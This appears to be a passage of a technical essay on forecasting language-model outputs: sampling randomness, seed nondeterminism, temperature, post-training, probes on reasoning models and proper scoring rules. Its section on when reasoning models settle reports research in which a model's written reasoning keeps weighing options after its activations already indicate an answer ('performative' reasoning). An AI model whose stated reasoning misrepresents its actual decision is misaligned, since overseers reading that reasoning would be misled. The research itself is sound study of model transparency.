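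The answer depends on the total variation distance d between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the predictor's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then d = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, show that two parties with the same random numbers, who cannot otherwise communicate, can agree with probability at least

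(1 − d) / (1 + d)

which is 0.9 / 1.1, or about 82%, in the example.

The bound can be proved by treating the shared random numbers as darts. Each answer has a column of height one with two marks, one at the model's probability pᵢ and one at the predictor's probability rᵢ. The darts land uniformly at random over the columns. The model returns the answer whose column contains the first dart to land below a model mark, and the predictor does the same with its own marks. If the first dart to land below at least one mark is below both marks in its column, the model and the predictor return the same answer. The area below both marks is Σ min(pᵢ, rᵢ) = 1 − d, and the area below at least one is Σ max(pᵢ, rᵢ) = 1 + d, so the two agree with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d).

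No method can guarantee more for every pair of distributions. The Gumbel method can do better for particular pairs, and Daliri and colleagues prove that it never does worse than the dart method. Their exact formula gives 89% for the example, compared with the 90% (1 − d) that would be possible if the two parties could compare their probabilities. So a predictor with access to the noise but somewhat wrong probabilities is right 89% of the time, compared with 70% for a predictor with perfect probabilities but no access to the noise.

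Knowing the noise can also make predictions worse. Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.99, but the predictor estimates that probability as 0.89. Applying the Gumbel method to the predictor's estimate gives the right answer 90% of the time, whereas always guessing A is right 99% of the time. Knowing the noise helps only when the predictor's errors are small compared with the uncertainty the noise would resolve.

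Errors also add up over a long text. With d = 0.01 at every step, the chance of agreement on each token is at least 98%, but the guaranteed chance of agreement on 100 tokens in a row is only about 14%. Karvonen and colleagues measured agreement in a real case of nearly right probabilities, where the first copy of the model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits and the second ran at full precision with the same seed. The copies agreed on 92–93% of tokens, but the second copy was put back on the first copy's text after every token, so mismatches could not accumulate.

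### Why a fixed seed may not fix the output

Even a person who sets the seed may get different answers to the same request. The usually suspected cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Computing a logit involves a great many such sums.

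The order of addition can change from one run to the next because servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the processor splits up its sums. A user cannot see who else is using the server, so the result looks random to that user. Another common theory blames the parallel cores of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, argues that this theory is mostly wrong for language models, because the same batch of requests gives the same numbers every time.

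The post describes a test of this at a temperature of zero, where the sampler should have no role. A large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

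Server load thus acts like a second hidden seed, and how much it limits accuracy depends on what is being forecast. The best guess at the whole text would have been right in under 8% of those runs. A forecast of the words right after "in" would have been right in 99.2% of them, and a forecast of the city in all of them.

Long agreement followed by a sudden split seems to be typical. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time, then again under a realistic load. The two versions of an answer usually matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost nothing in common token by token.

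Preventing this slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another inference engine. The mode generates each request's Gumbel noise from that request's own seed, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. The average slowdown was about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing this mode could slow all the others, cutting a server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text normally, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and rolls back where the results differ.

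The fixes are also less complete than they first appeared. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. This is a strict test, because different logits do not always lead to different tokens. Most of the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison on one Llama model, but all four that they tried on a Gemma model failed some comparisons of every kind. Their own engine, whose design they verified with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

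Users of commercial services mostly have little control over whether the same request produces the same output. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, asked a language model to write a program simulating a small block-stacking world, and sent the same request, byte for byte and with the same seed, 50 times. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 were exactly correct. When they varied the seed, 14 of 25 were correct, though with samples this small the underlying rates may not differ. Rounding may have caused the variation under a fixed seed, but so could a provider that ignores the seed or sends requests to differently configured machines.

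Rounding matters little to a predictor that never had the seed, because at ordinary temperatures a tiny change in the logits makes a tiny change in the probabilities and barely moves the ceiling. It mainly hurts forecasts that depend on replaying the noise, or on the assumption that a temperature of zero makes the output certain. A software fault can do more damage. Karvonen and colleagues mention one in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, which would have made any forecast based on the model's own probabilities less accurate.

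### How temperature moves the ceiling

For a single token, raising the temperature lowers the ceiling. The largest probability can be written as

p_max = 1 / Σ exp((zᵢ − z_max) / T)

where z_max is the highest logit. Every exponent is zero or negative, so raising T brings each term closer to one, the sum grows and p_max falls. In the A/B/C example the ceiling is 91% at a temperature of 0.5, 70% at 1 and 52% at 2. It approaches 100% as the temperature goes to zero and one third as it grows without limit. Top-p sampling can raise the ceiling too: with p = 0.8, the sampler drops C, and the probability of A goes up to 78%.

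An outcome that depends on several tokens may not follow this rule. In the earlier example, a model begins with "Rome" (0.4), "Paris" (0.35) or "It's" (0.25, always leading to Paris). Lowering the temperature from 1 makes "Rome", the most likely first token, even more likely. The probability of Paris therefore falls, reaching 50% at a temperature of about 0.38, and keeps falling until Rome is certain.

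| Temperature | Ceiling, A/B/C | Ceiling, Rome or Paris | Best guess, Rome or Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 79% | Rome |
| 0.38 | 96% | 50% | either |
| 0.5 | 91% | 54% | Paris |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | Paris |
| 2 | 52% | 63% | Paris |

Between temperatures of 0.38 and 2, raising the temperature makes this answer easier to predict, even though every uncertain token becomes harder to predict. Very high temperatures can also make the outcome easier to predict if the text breaks down into gibberish. "No valid answer" then becomes the most likely outcome, and a predictor can be right nearly every time by forecasting it.

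Real models vary a great deal in how sensitive they are to these settings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested several on science and mathematics questions, first at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 and then at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. The score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 78% to 63.5% in its base version, which has learned only to continue text. The version trained further to follow instructions slipped from 78.5% to 75.9%. At 8 billion parameters, the base model fell from 54% to 37% and the instruction-tuned one from 63% to 50.5%. These drops show how much probability moves between right and wrong answers when the settings change, though test scores are not ceilings.

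### Post-training makes models more predictable

The difference between the two 70-billion-parameter models suggests that post-training also affects the ceiling. After a base model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. This post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations.

Yang and colleagues measure the effect with a branching factor, which converts the average entropy per token into an equivalent number of equally likely choices. A branching factor of 8, for example, corresponds to three bits per token. In the Llama models they tested, post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its previous value overall. At the start of an answer it could fall much further, from 12 to 1.2.

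A branching factor of 1.2 is an entropy of about 0.26 bits. By Hellman and Raviv's bound, the best guess at such a token is wrong at most about 13% of the time on average, so the accuracy ceiling for the next token is at least about 87%. A branching factor of 12 constrains the ceiling less tightly, because distributions with the same entropy can have very different ceilings.

The stage of post-training that concentrates outputs most seems to depend on the recipe. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its intermediate stages, training on example answers lowered the branching factor on a story-writing task by 42%, and training on preferences lowered it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, at 26% compared with 15% for example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed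 three versions of the newer Olmo 3 and also found that the stage depended on the training data. It found that the loss of diversity was in the weights and did not come from reasoning step by step before answering.

These results are mostly about wording, and a model can vary its wording without changing its answer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measures diversity of meaning, which is closer to diversity of outcomes. Larger models were more diverse among base models but less diverse among post-trained ones, and more post-training examples reduced diversity further. If that holds generally, ceilings measured on an older or smaller model will often be too low for its successors. A probe's accuracy could then rise from one model generation to the next without any improvement in the probe.

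### Many runs are easier to predict than one

Another way past the limit is to forecast the majority answer over several runs instead of the answer on a single run. If a model answers A with probability 0.7, the probability that A is the majority answer is 0.84 over five runs and about 0.98 over 25. A predictor that always forecasts "mostly A" will be right that often, although its ceiling on each run is still 70%.

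Forecasting the majority answer over several runs raises the limit because chance errors in different runs partly cancel out. The gain is slow when the odds are close. If one of two answers has a probability of 0.55, the majority of 25 runs is predictable only about 69% of the time. If both have a probability of exactly 0.5, the majority of any odd number of runs is predictable only half the time.

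Yang and colleagues observed the cancelling when they resampled models' answers to the same science and mathematics questions and measured how much the score varied from sample to sample. For the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the standard deviation fell from 27.8 percentage points with single answers to 9.2 when a vote of 16 answers decided each question. For the instruction-tuned version, it fell from 16.4 points to 5.1.

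Counts behave in the same way, which is most useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something unwanted with probability 0.002 on each run. The best forecast for any one run is that it will not happen. That forecast is right 99.8% of the time and useless as a warning. Over 100,000 independent runs, however, the behaviour will occur about 200 times, give or take 14:

expected count = 100,000 × 0.002 = 200

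standard deviation = √(100,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 14

An operator could plan for 172 to 228 cases and be right about 95% of the time, but could not predict which runs they would be.

Over 100,000 runs, the predictor's own errors can soon matter more than the randomness of sampling. A forecaster who puts the probability at 0.003 when it is 0.002 will expect 300 cases instead of 200, an error of seven standard deviations. With more runs, the error grows relative to the sampling noise. The standard deviation of 14 also assumes that no hidden factor affects many runs at once. If the probability is 0.001 on some days and 0.003 on others, say because the operator changes the model's instructions, the count for a day of 100,000 runs will be near 100 or near 300, and almost never near 200.

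## When during generation does the outcome become predictable?

A language model's final answer tends to become more predictable as the text grows, because each sampled token joins the prefix and so affects the activations. Before any tokens are sampled, the activations determine only the probability of each outcome, not which one a given run will produce. By the time the model writes its answer letter, sampling usually has little effect on which letter appears.

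Researchers want to know when during generation a model's answer settles, especially in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Stopping such a model once its answer has settled would save a lot of computation.

### Knowing the odds and computing them

The outcome distribution is a sum over far too many continuations to add up one by one. In a simpler model where each token depended only on the one before it, paths that reached the same token could share the rest of the calculation, and the amount of computation would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) explains that a neural network's activations depend on the whole history, so the paths never merge. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast exact method, and most computer scientists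 doubt that one exists.

The practical substitute is to sample rollouts and count. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the variance of such an average for any feature of the text. For an outcome that either happens or does not, their formula reduces to a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the outcome's probability and n the number of independent rollouts. If p is 0.6, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points with 30 rollouts and 4.9 with 100. Getting it down to one point takes 2,400 rollouts, and that is for a single prefix. Repeating the exercise after each token of a 1,000-token answer would take 2.4 million.

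A probe replaces repeated rollouts with one small calculation on the activations, but it can fail even when random sampling barely affects the outcome. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers and asked it to write out its reasoning. It solved 98.7% of them. The accuracy ceiling at the prompt was therefore at least about 98.7%, because a predictor that solved every puzzle would have forecast the model's answer that often. A probe on the activations at the prompt got 17.8%, no better than guessing. Larger probes memorised their training examples and did no better on new ones. Nearly all of these errors came from computation the model had not yet done at the prompt and did later in its written reasoning, rather than from random sampling.

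By the same argument, a model's score on any test with known answers is a lower limit on the average ceiling at the prompt.

### The odds have no drift, but the ceiling rises

Each new token changes the probability of an outcome, but the expected change is zero. The probability before the token is the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each token is:

P(A | prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) × P(A | prefix + token)

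The probability of an outcome A, given the text so far, equals the average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by the probability of each token. This follows from the law of total probability. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and its expected change is zero, so the text so far can't be used to predict that the probability of A will rise on average.

Re and colleagues use this in an estimator that adds up the expected changes in an approximate outcome probability along a sampled text, using next-token probabilities that the model has to compute anyway. If the approximation were exact, every expected change would be zero and the estimator would have no sampling error. The exact probability isn't known in advance, but rough approximations still help. In one experiment on the readability scores of generated stories, approximations learned from samples reduced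 the variance of an existing method by about 12%.

Sampling a token can raise the accuracy ceiling for forecasting a model's final answer. Suppose a model will end on answer A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4, and that the next token is an even choice between two words. The first word would raise the probability of A to 0.9, and the second would lower it to 0.3. Before the token is sampled, the best forecast is A, which is right 60% of the time. Afterward, the best forecast is A if the first word was sampled, which is right 90% of the time, and B if the second was, which is right 70% of the time. The average ceiling therefore rises from 60% to 80%.

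| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ceiling | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the token | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.971 |
| After the first word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.469 |
| After the second word | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.881 |
| Average after the token | 0.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.675 |

The average probability of A has not changed, but the average ceiling has risen from 60% to 80%. A predictor that ignored the new word and kept guessing A would still be right 60% of the time. A predictor that switches to B after the second of the two words gains 20 points. The average ceiling can never fall, because a predictor can always ignore the new token. It stays the same if no possible token changes which answer is most likely. For example, if the two words had led to 70/30 and 50/50 splits between A and B, the average ceiling would have stayed at 60%.

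The token in the example supplies 0.971 − 0.675 ≈ 0.30 bits of information about the answer. An even choice between two words carries one bit, so the other 0.70 bits concern something else, such as wording. Over a whole text, the tokens' contributions add up on average to the starting entropy, here 0.971 bits, because the answer is known by the end.

A particular run can become harder to predict as it is generated, even when the average accuracy ceiling doesn't fall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering A and a 10% chance of answering B. There is a 20% chance that its next word is "Wait", after which A and B are equally likely, while any other word makes A certain. The ceiling averaged over all runs stays at 90%, but it drops to 50% in a run that contains "Wait".

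Sorting runs by their final answer can make the odds appear to drift. In the 60/40 example, the probability of A rises from 60% to an average of 75% after the token in runs that end in A, and the probability of B rises from 40% to an average of 62.5% in runs that end in B. A graph of "confidence in the eventual answer" will therefore slope upwards for any model whose runs vary, because the researcher chose which answer to follow after seeing how each run ended.

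Measuring position as a fraction of the finished reasoning also involves hindsight, because it depends on where the original run stopped. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) restarted the reasoning model Qwen3-32B from points along its solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The share of correct continuations fell from 81% halfway through the reasoning to 68% at nine-tenths, and Wang and Zhu suggest that the later tokens disturb an answer the model could already reach. But if the continuations ran under the original settings, the average chance of a correct answer could not fall between one fixed token count and a later one. Measuring position by fraction, or setting a tighter token limit on the continuations, could have produced the decline even if the later reasoning did no harm.

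### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues worked out a way to follow the outcome distribution through a text one token at a time. They call it Forking Paths Analysis, and it has six steps:

1. Generate one answer to a question, for instance by greedy decoding, and keep it as the base path.
2. At every position in the base path, list the tokens the model might have written there. They kept up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
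3. Attach each of these tokens to the text before it and sample 30 completions.
4. Have a second language model extract the final answer from every completion.
5. Combine the answers into an outcome distribution for each candidate token, then average these distributions using the tokens' probabilities. The result is one outcome distribution per position.
6. Measure how far each of these distributions lies from the first one, and test the resulting series for abrupt changes.

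The last step uses a Bayesian change-point model, which divides the series into segments, fits a separate straight line to each, and compares the fit with that of a single line. The test counts a change when the evidence favours at least one break by more than nine to one.

The analysis takes about a million tokens per base path, or roughly $2 at the prices of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model the researchers studied. They limited the analysis to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

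GPT-3.5 is several generations old and did not produce a reasoning model's long chains of thought, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The share of questions with at least one abrupt change was zero on a simple coin-tracking puzzle, 27% on school mathematics, 43% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 63% on a task that involved joining the last letters of names. The decisive token was sometimes an obvious one, such as the first digit of an acceleration in a physics question, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In a mathematics question, however, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail the solution did not need.

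They also calculated the probability that sampling along a base path would never lead to a very different outcome distribution. The average probability ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on a set of algebra problems.

Two features of the method affect how to read its graphs. Greedy decoding does not draw tokens at random, so the no-drift rule does not apply along a greedy base path, and the odds can move steadily towards an answer that most sampled runs would not reach. The formula also weights each completion by its probability. If the completions were already sampled in proportion to those probabilities, this weighting counts their probabilities twice and makes the distributions look more settled than they are.

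### When reasoning models settle

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so running 30 restarts at every position takes a great deal of compute. Two prominent studies from 2026 instead used forced answers, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short, close it, and make the model answer immediately.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" after every sentence the model generated, decoded greedily, and recorded the highest probability the model gave to any token at the start of the answer. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence where this probability rises most. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science questions.

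Confidence usually rose in one large jump rather than gradually. In 3,119 solutions by gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. The timing of the jump depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the jump, the reasoning often included further doubts and checks, but these had little effect on the answer the model gave when forced to give one.

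One test of the boundary altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs after 20% of the numbers before the boundary were changed, and in 95% after 20% of those beyond it were changed. The comparison is a little uneven because the runs with early changes lost all the later text, which might have corrected the errors, while the runs with late changes kept the original early text.

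Some of the pattern follows from how Scalena and colleagues chose their data. They dropped every solution in which the model was already right without reasoning, and every one in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than half. Each remaining solution therefore contains a substantial rise in confidence, and one sentence must contribute the most to it. This makes the 4.6-fold ratio better evidence of a sudden change than the existence of a boundary is. They acknowledge that greedy decoding ignores the full distribution. A sentence that moved the odds from 90/10 to 60/40 would leave the forced answer unchanged.

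A more basic difficulty is that a forced answer may differ from the answer the model would reach by itself. Wang and Zhu compared the two on MATH-500. One-tenth of the way through Qwen3-32B's reasoning, at least six of eight free continuations were correct on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model answered −50 in all eight free continuations but 50 when forced. The gap nearly disappeared by 70% of the way through the reasoning.

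Forced answers can be stable but wrong. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) looked for the point at which successive forced answers first agreed and found one in 679 of 684 solutions, half of the time within the first tenth of the solution. Answers taken that early were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished. Rewording the request often changed the early answer. Early forced answers are therefore often poor forecasts of the final outcome.

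In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined forced answers with two other forecasts of a model's final choice. One came from probes on the model's activations, and the other from a second language model that read the reasoning so far and judged which option, if any, it was leading to. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two four-option multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

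On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text took much longer to reach similar accuracy. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave one option a probability of at least 90% from the first step on. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, since the text still discusses several options after the activations already indicate one.

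On GPQA-Diamond, all three forecasts started much lower and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On the harder test, then, the answer became predictable from the text about as fast as from the activations. The gap between the tests was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

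A probe that used one token's activations at a time averaged 32% on MMLU-Redux, close to chance, while one that pooled the activations of all tokens so far averaged 88%. Information about the answer seems to be located at particular tokens, so a forecast from the latest token alone can miss it.

The probe's early accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was low mostly because it lacked the solutions to the problems, so the low accuracy is not evidence that chance decides more of the answers there. Wang and Zhu report that GPT-OSS 120B scored 84% on the test when sampled at a temperature of 1, so a predictor given the correct answers would have forecast about 84% of the model's choices before any reasoning. The probe for the same model averaged 51% over the whole course of the reasoning. The two studies used different reasoning settings, and Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe on MMLU-Redux, but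 a gap of 33 points is too large to attribute to random sampling.

### What "decodable early" can mean

When a probe reads the final answer from an early prefix, the prompt may have settled the answer, or an early random draw may have done so. The answer may also still be open, with the probe picking the favourite. Restarting the model separates these cases:

| State of the answer | Restarts from the prompt | Restarts from the early prefix |
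|---|---|---|
| Settled by the prompt | Agree | Agree |
| Settled by an early draw | Differ | Agree |
| Still open | Differ | Differ |

A probe can score well in all three cases. If every prefix leaves the model split 80/20 between two answers, a probe that names the more likely one will be right 80% of the time, even though neither answer is settled. Zur and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by training their probe on distributions estimated from restarts. Boppana and colleagues sampled both models at temperatures above zero and scored the probes against single responses, so their results cannot distinguish the three cases. The answers that probes could decode from the first step of an MMLU-Redux response probably belong in the first row, because the model had sampled hardly any tokens by then.

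Wang and Zhu came closest to making the comparison. On MATH-500, the majority answer of eight fresh runs from the prompt had an accuracy only 1.4 points lower than that of eight continuations from a tenth of the way in. The prompt had apparently already settled the answer to most of those problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the fresh runs did 14 to 20 points worse than a method that used continuations, and Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that the early reasoning is essential there. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that a single complete run, which also starts from the prompt, did about as well as the method with continuations. The fresh runs more likely did worse because a token limit cut some of them off.

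Definitions of commitment often rely on hindsight as well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can give the correct answer at some point from whether that answer stays correct at every later point checked. The second property depends on the rest of the run, so two runs with the same prefix, and therefore the same activations, can differ in whether they were "committed" at that point if one later samples a token that changes its answer.

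A probe may also be detecting the option the model is about to name rather than an answer it has settled on. Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han and colleagues trained separate probes for the next option the model would mention and for its final answer, and tested both just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate in their puzzles. The next-option probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In the model's conclusion, the final answer could be read correctly 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 86% of the time one token before. On these puzzles, high accuracy for the final answer mostly meant that the model was about to write it.

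The order reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where a probe that pooled the whole prefix could predict the final answer more easily than the next option. The probe beat the best constant guess by 40 points even at positions before the reasoning had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was forecasting the model's behaviour and not just solving the questions. Generation would have to be restarted from the prompt to tell whether those mistakes were fixed from the beginning or came from tokens sampled early.

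## How should a forecast of the whole distribution be scored?

Researchers often judge a probe by its accuracy, which works well enough if only the probe's top choice matters. Accuracy is a poor test of a forecast of the whole outcome distribution because it depends only on which outcome the forecast gives the largest probability. On the A/B/C question, where the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, forecasts of 0.98/0.01/0.01 and 0.34/0.33/0.33 are both right 70% of the time, as is a forecast that gives the true probabilities.

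A better score has to use the stated probabilities, but some obvious ways of doing this give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they know to be false.

### Proper and improper scores

Absolute error is a natural first attempt. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.7. Count a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0, and let r be the forecast probability of a refusal. The expected absolute error is

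0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r = 0.7 − 0.4r

which keeps falling until r reaches 1. A forecaster who knows that the probability is 0.7 can expect an error of 0.42 by saying so, and only 0.30 by claiming that a refusal is certain. Squaring the error fixes the problem. The expected squared error is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is lowest at r = 0.7.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an even odder example. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A forecaster who gives every colour a probability of zero, which can't be right, has a total error of only 1.

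The linear score, which is the probability a forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred, has the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal. On the A/B/C question, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected score of 0.54, while claiming that A is certain gives 0.70.

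A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because many false forecasts have the same expected accuracy as the true probabilities. Absolute error and the linear score are not proper.

The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters under the existing systems might be "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected, and proposed squared error as a remedy. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956.

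### The log and Brier scores

The two most common strictly proper scores are the log score, which is log₂(1/r) when the outcome that occurred had a forecast probability of r, and the Brier score. Let rᵢ be the forecast probability of outcome i, and let yᵢ be 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Then

Brier score = Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)²

The log score and the Brier score are both losses, so lower is better. If a forecaster states the true probabilities for the A/B/C question and the model answers B, the log score is log₂(1/0.2) = 2.322 bits and the Brier score is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14.

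The Brier score runs from 0, for a correct forecast made with certainty, to 2, for a wrong one made with certainty. Many researchers use a version for yes/no outcomes that counts only the "yes" term and is half as large. A forecast of 0.5 then scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, so comparing scores across studies requires knowing which version each one uses.

In Brier's example, ten real forecasts of rain had an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and a forecast of 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Brier wrote that forecasters who used only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were fooling only themselves.

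The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel show that it is the only smooth proper score with this property, apart from rescaled versions of it. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability, so it can favor a forecast that gave the actual outcome less probability. For example, if the model answers A, a forecast of 0.55/0.45/0 for A/B/C has a Brier score of 0.405, and a forecast of 0.5/0.25/0.25 has a better score of 0.375.

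### Entropy plus divergence

The expected loss splits in two for every proper score, as it does for the log score:

expected loss = entropy term + divergence

The entropy term is the expected loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities. It depends only on those probabilities and is the score floor. The divergence is the extra expected loss from a particular forecast. It is never negative if the score is proper, and it is zero only for the true probabilities if the score is strictly proper.

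For the Brier score, each outcome can be treated separately. Since yᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ, the expected value of (yᵢ − rᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − rᵢ)². Adding these up over all outcomes gives the terms in the second row of this table:

| Score | Entropy term | Divergence | Floor for A/B/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) | Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/rᵢ) | 1.157 bits |
| Brier | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)² | 0.46 |
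| Error rate | 1 − p_max | p_max − p of the outcome guessed | 0.30 |

The Brier floor of 0.46 is also the probability that two runs of the model give different answers. The last row shows that the accuracy ceiling is a special case of the same result, because one minus the ceiling is the entropy term for the error rate.

The converse also holds, and it gives a recipe for making proper scores. The statistician Leonard Savage described it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a rigorous version. For yes/no outcomes, it can be done with a pencil:

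1. Draw any curve that bends downwards over the interval from 0 to 1. Its height at p will be the entropy term.
2. Draw the tangent to the curve at the forecast r.
3. The height of the tangent at 1 is the loss if the answer is "yes", and its height at 0 is the loss if the answer is "no".

The expected loss is then the tangent's height at the true probability p. A tangent to such a curve never falls below it, so the expected loss is at least the curve's height at p, and the divergence is the difference between the two heights. The Brier score comes from the curve 2p(1 − p). If the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, the tangent's height at 0.7 is 0.50 and the curve's is 0.42, so the divergence is 0.08.

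The error-rate curve rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.5, then falls in a straight line. All points on the same side of the peak share one tangent, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected accuracy.

### Three forecasters

Suppose three forecasters predict the A/B/C question. One states the true probabilities, one is overconfident and states 0.98/0.01/0.01, and one gives each letter a probability of one third.

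| Forecaster | Expected accuracy | Expected log score (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70% | 1.157 | 0.460 |
| Overconfident | 70% | 2.014 | 0.583 |
| Uniform | no top choice | 1.585 | 0.667 |

The exact and overconfident forecasters are equally accurate, but the exact one does better on both proper scores. The overconfident forecaster beats the uniform one on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score.

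The two scores rank the forecasters differently because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, relative to what it rewards for confident correct forecasts. When the model answers A, the overconfident forecaster's log score is 1.56 bits better than the uniform forecaster's. When the model answers B or C, it is 5.06 bits worse, which is 3.25 times as large a difference. On the Brier score, the overconfident forecaster does better by 0.67 when the answer is A and worse by 1.27 otherwise, a ratio of only 1.9. The model answers A 2.33 times as often as it answers B or C, so the overconfident forecaster does better than the uniform one on the average Brier score but worse on the average log score.

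Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so researchers must choose a score based on what the forecast is for. They should also choose it before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick the score on which their preferred probe does best.

The log score is the better choice when small probabilities matter or when the forecast is of a sequence. The log score of a whole text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens, each given the text before it, while the Brier score has no rule this simple. The log score's main drawback is that the loss is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens. A common fix is to set a minimum forecast probability. A minimum of 0.001, for example, limits the loss on any run to about 10 bits.

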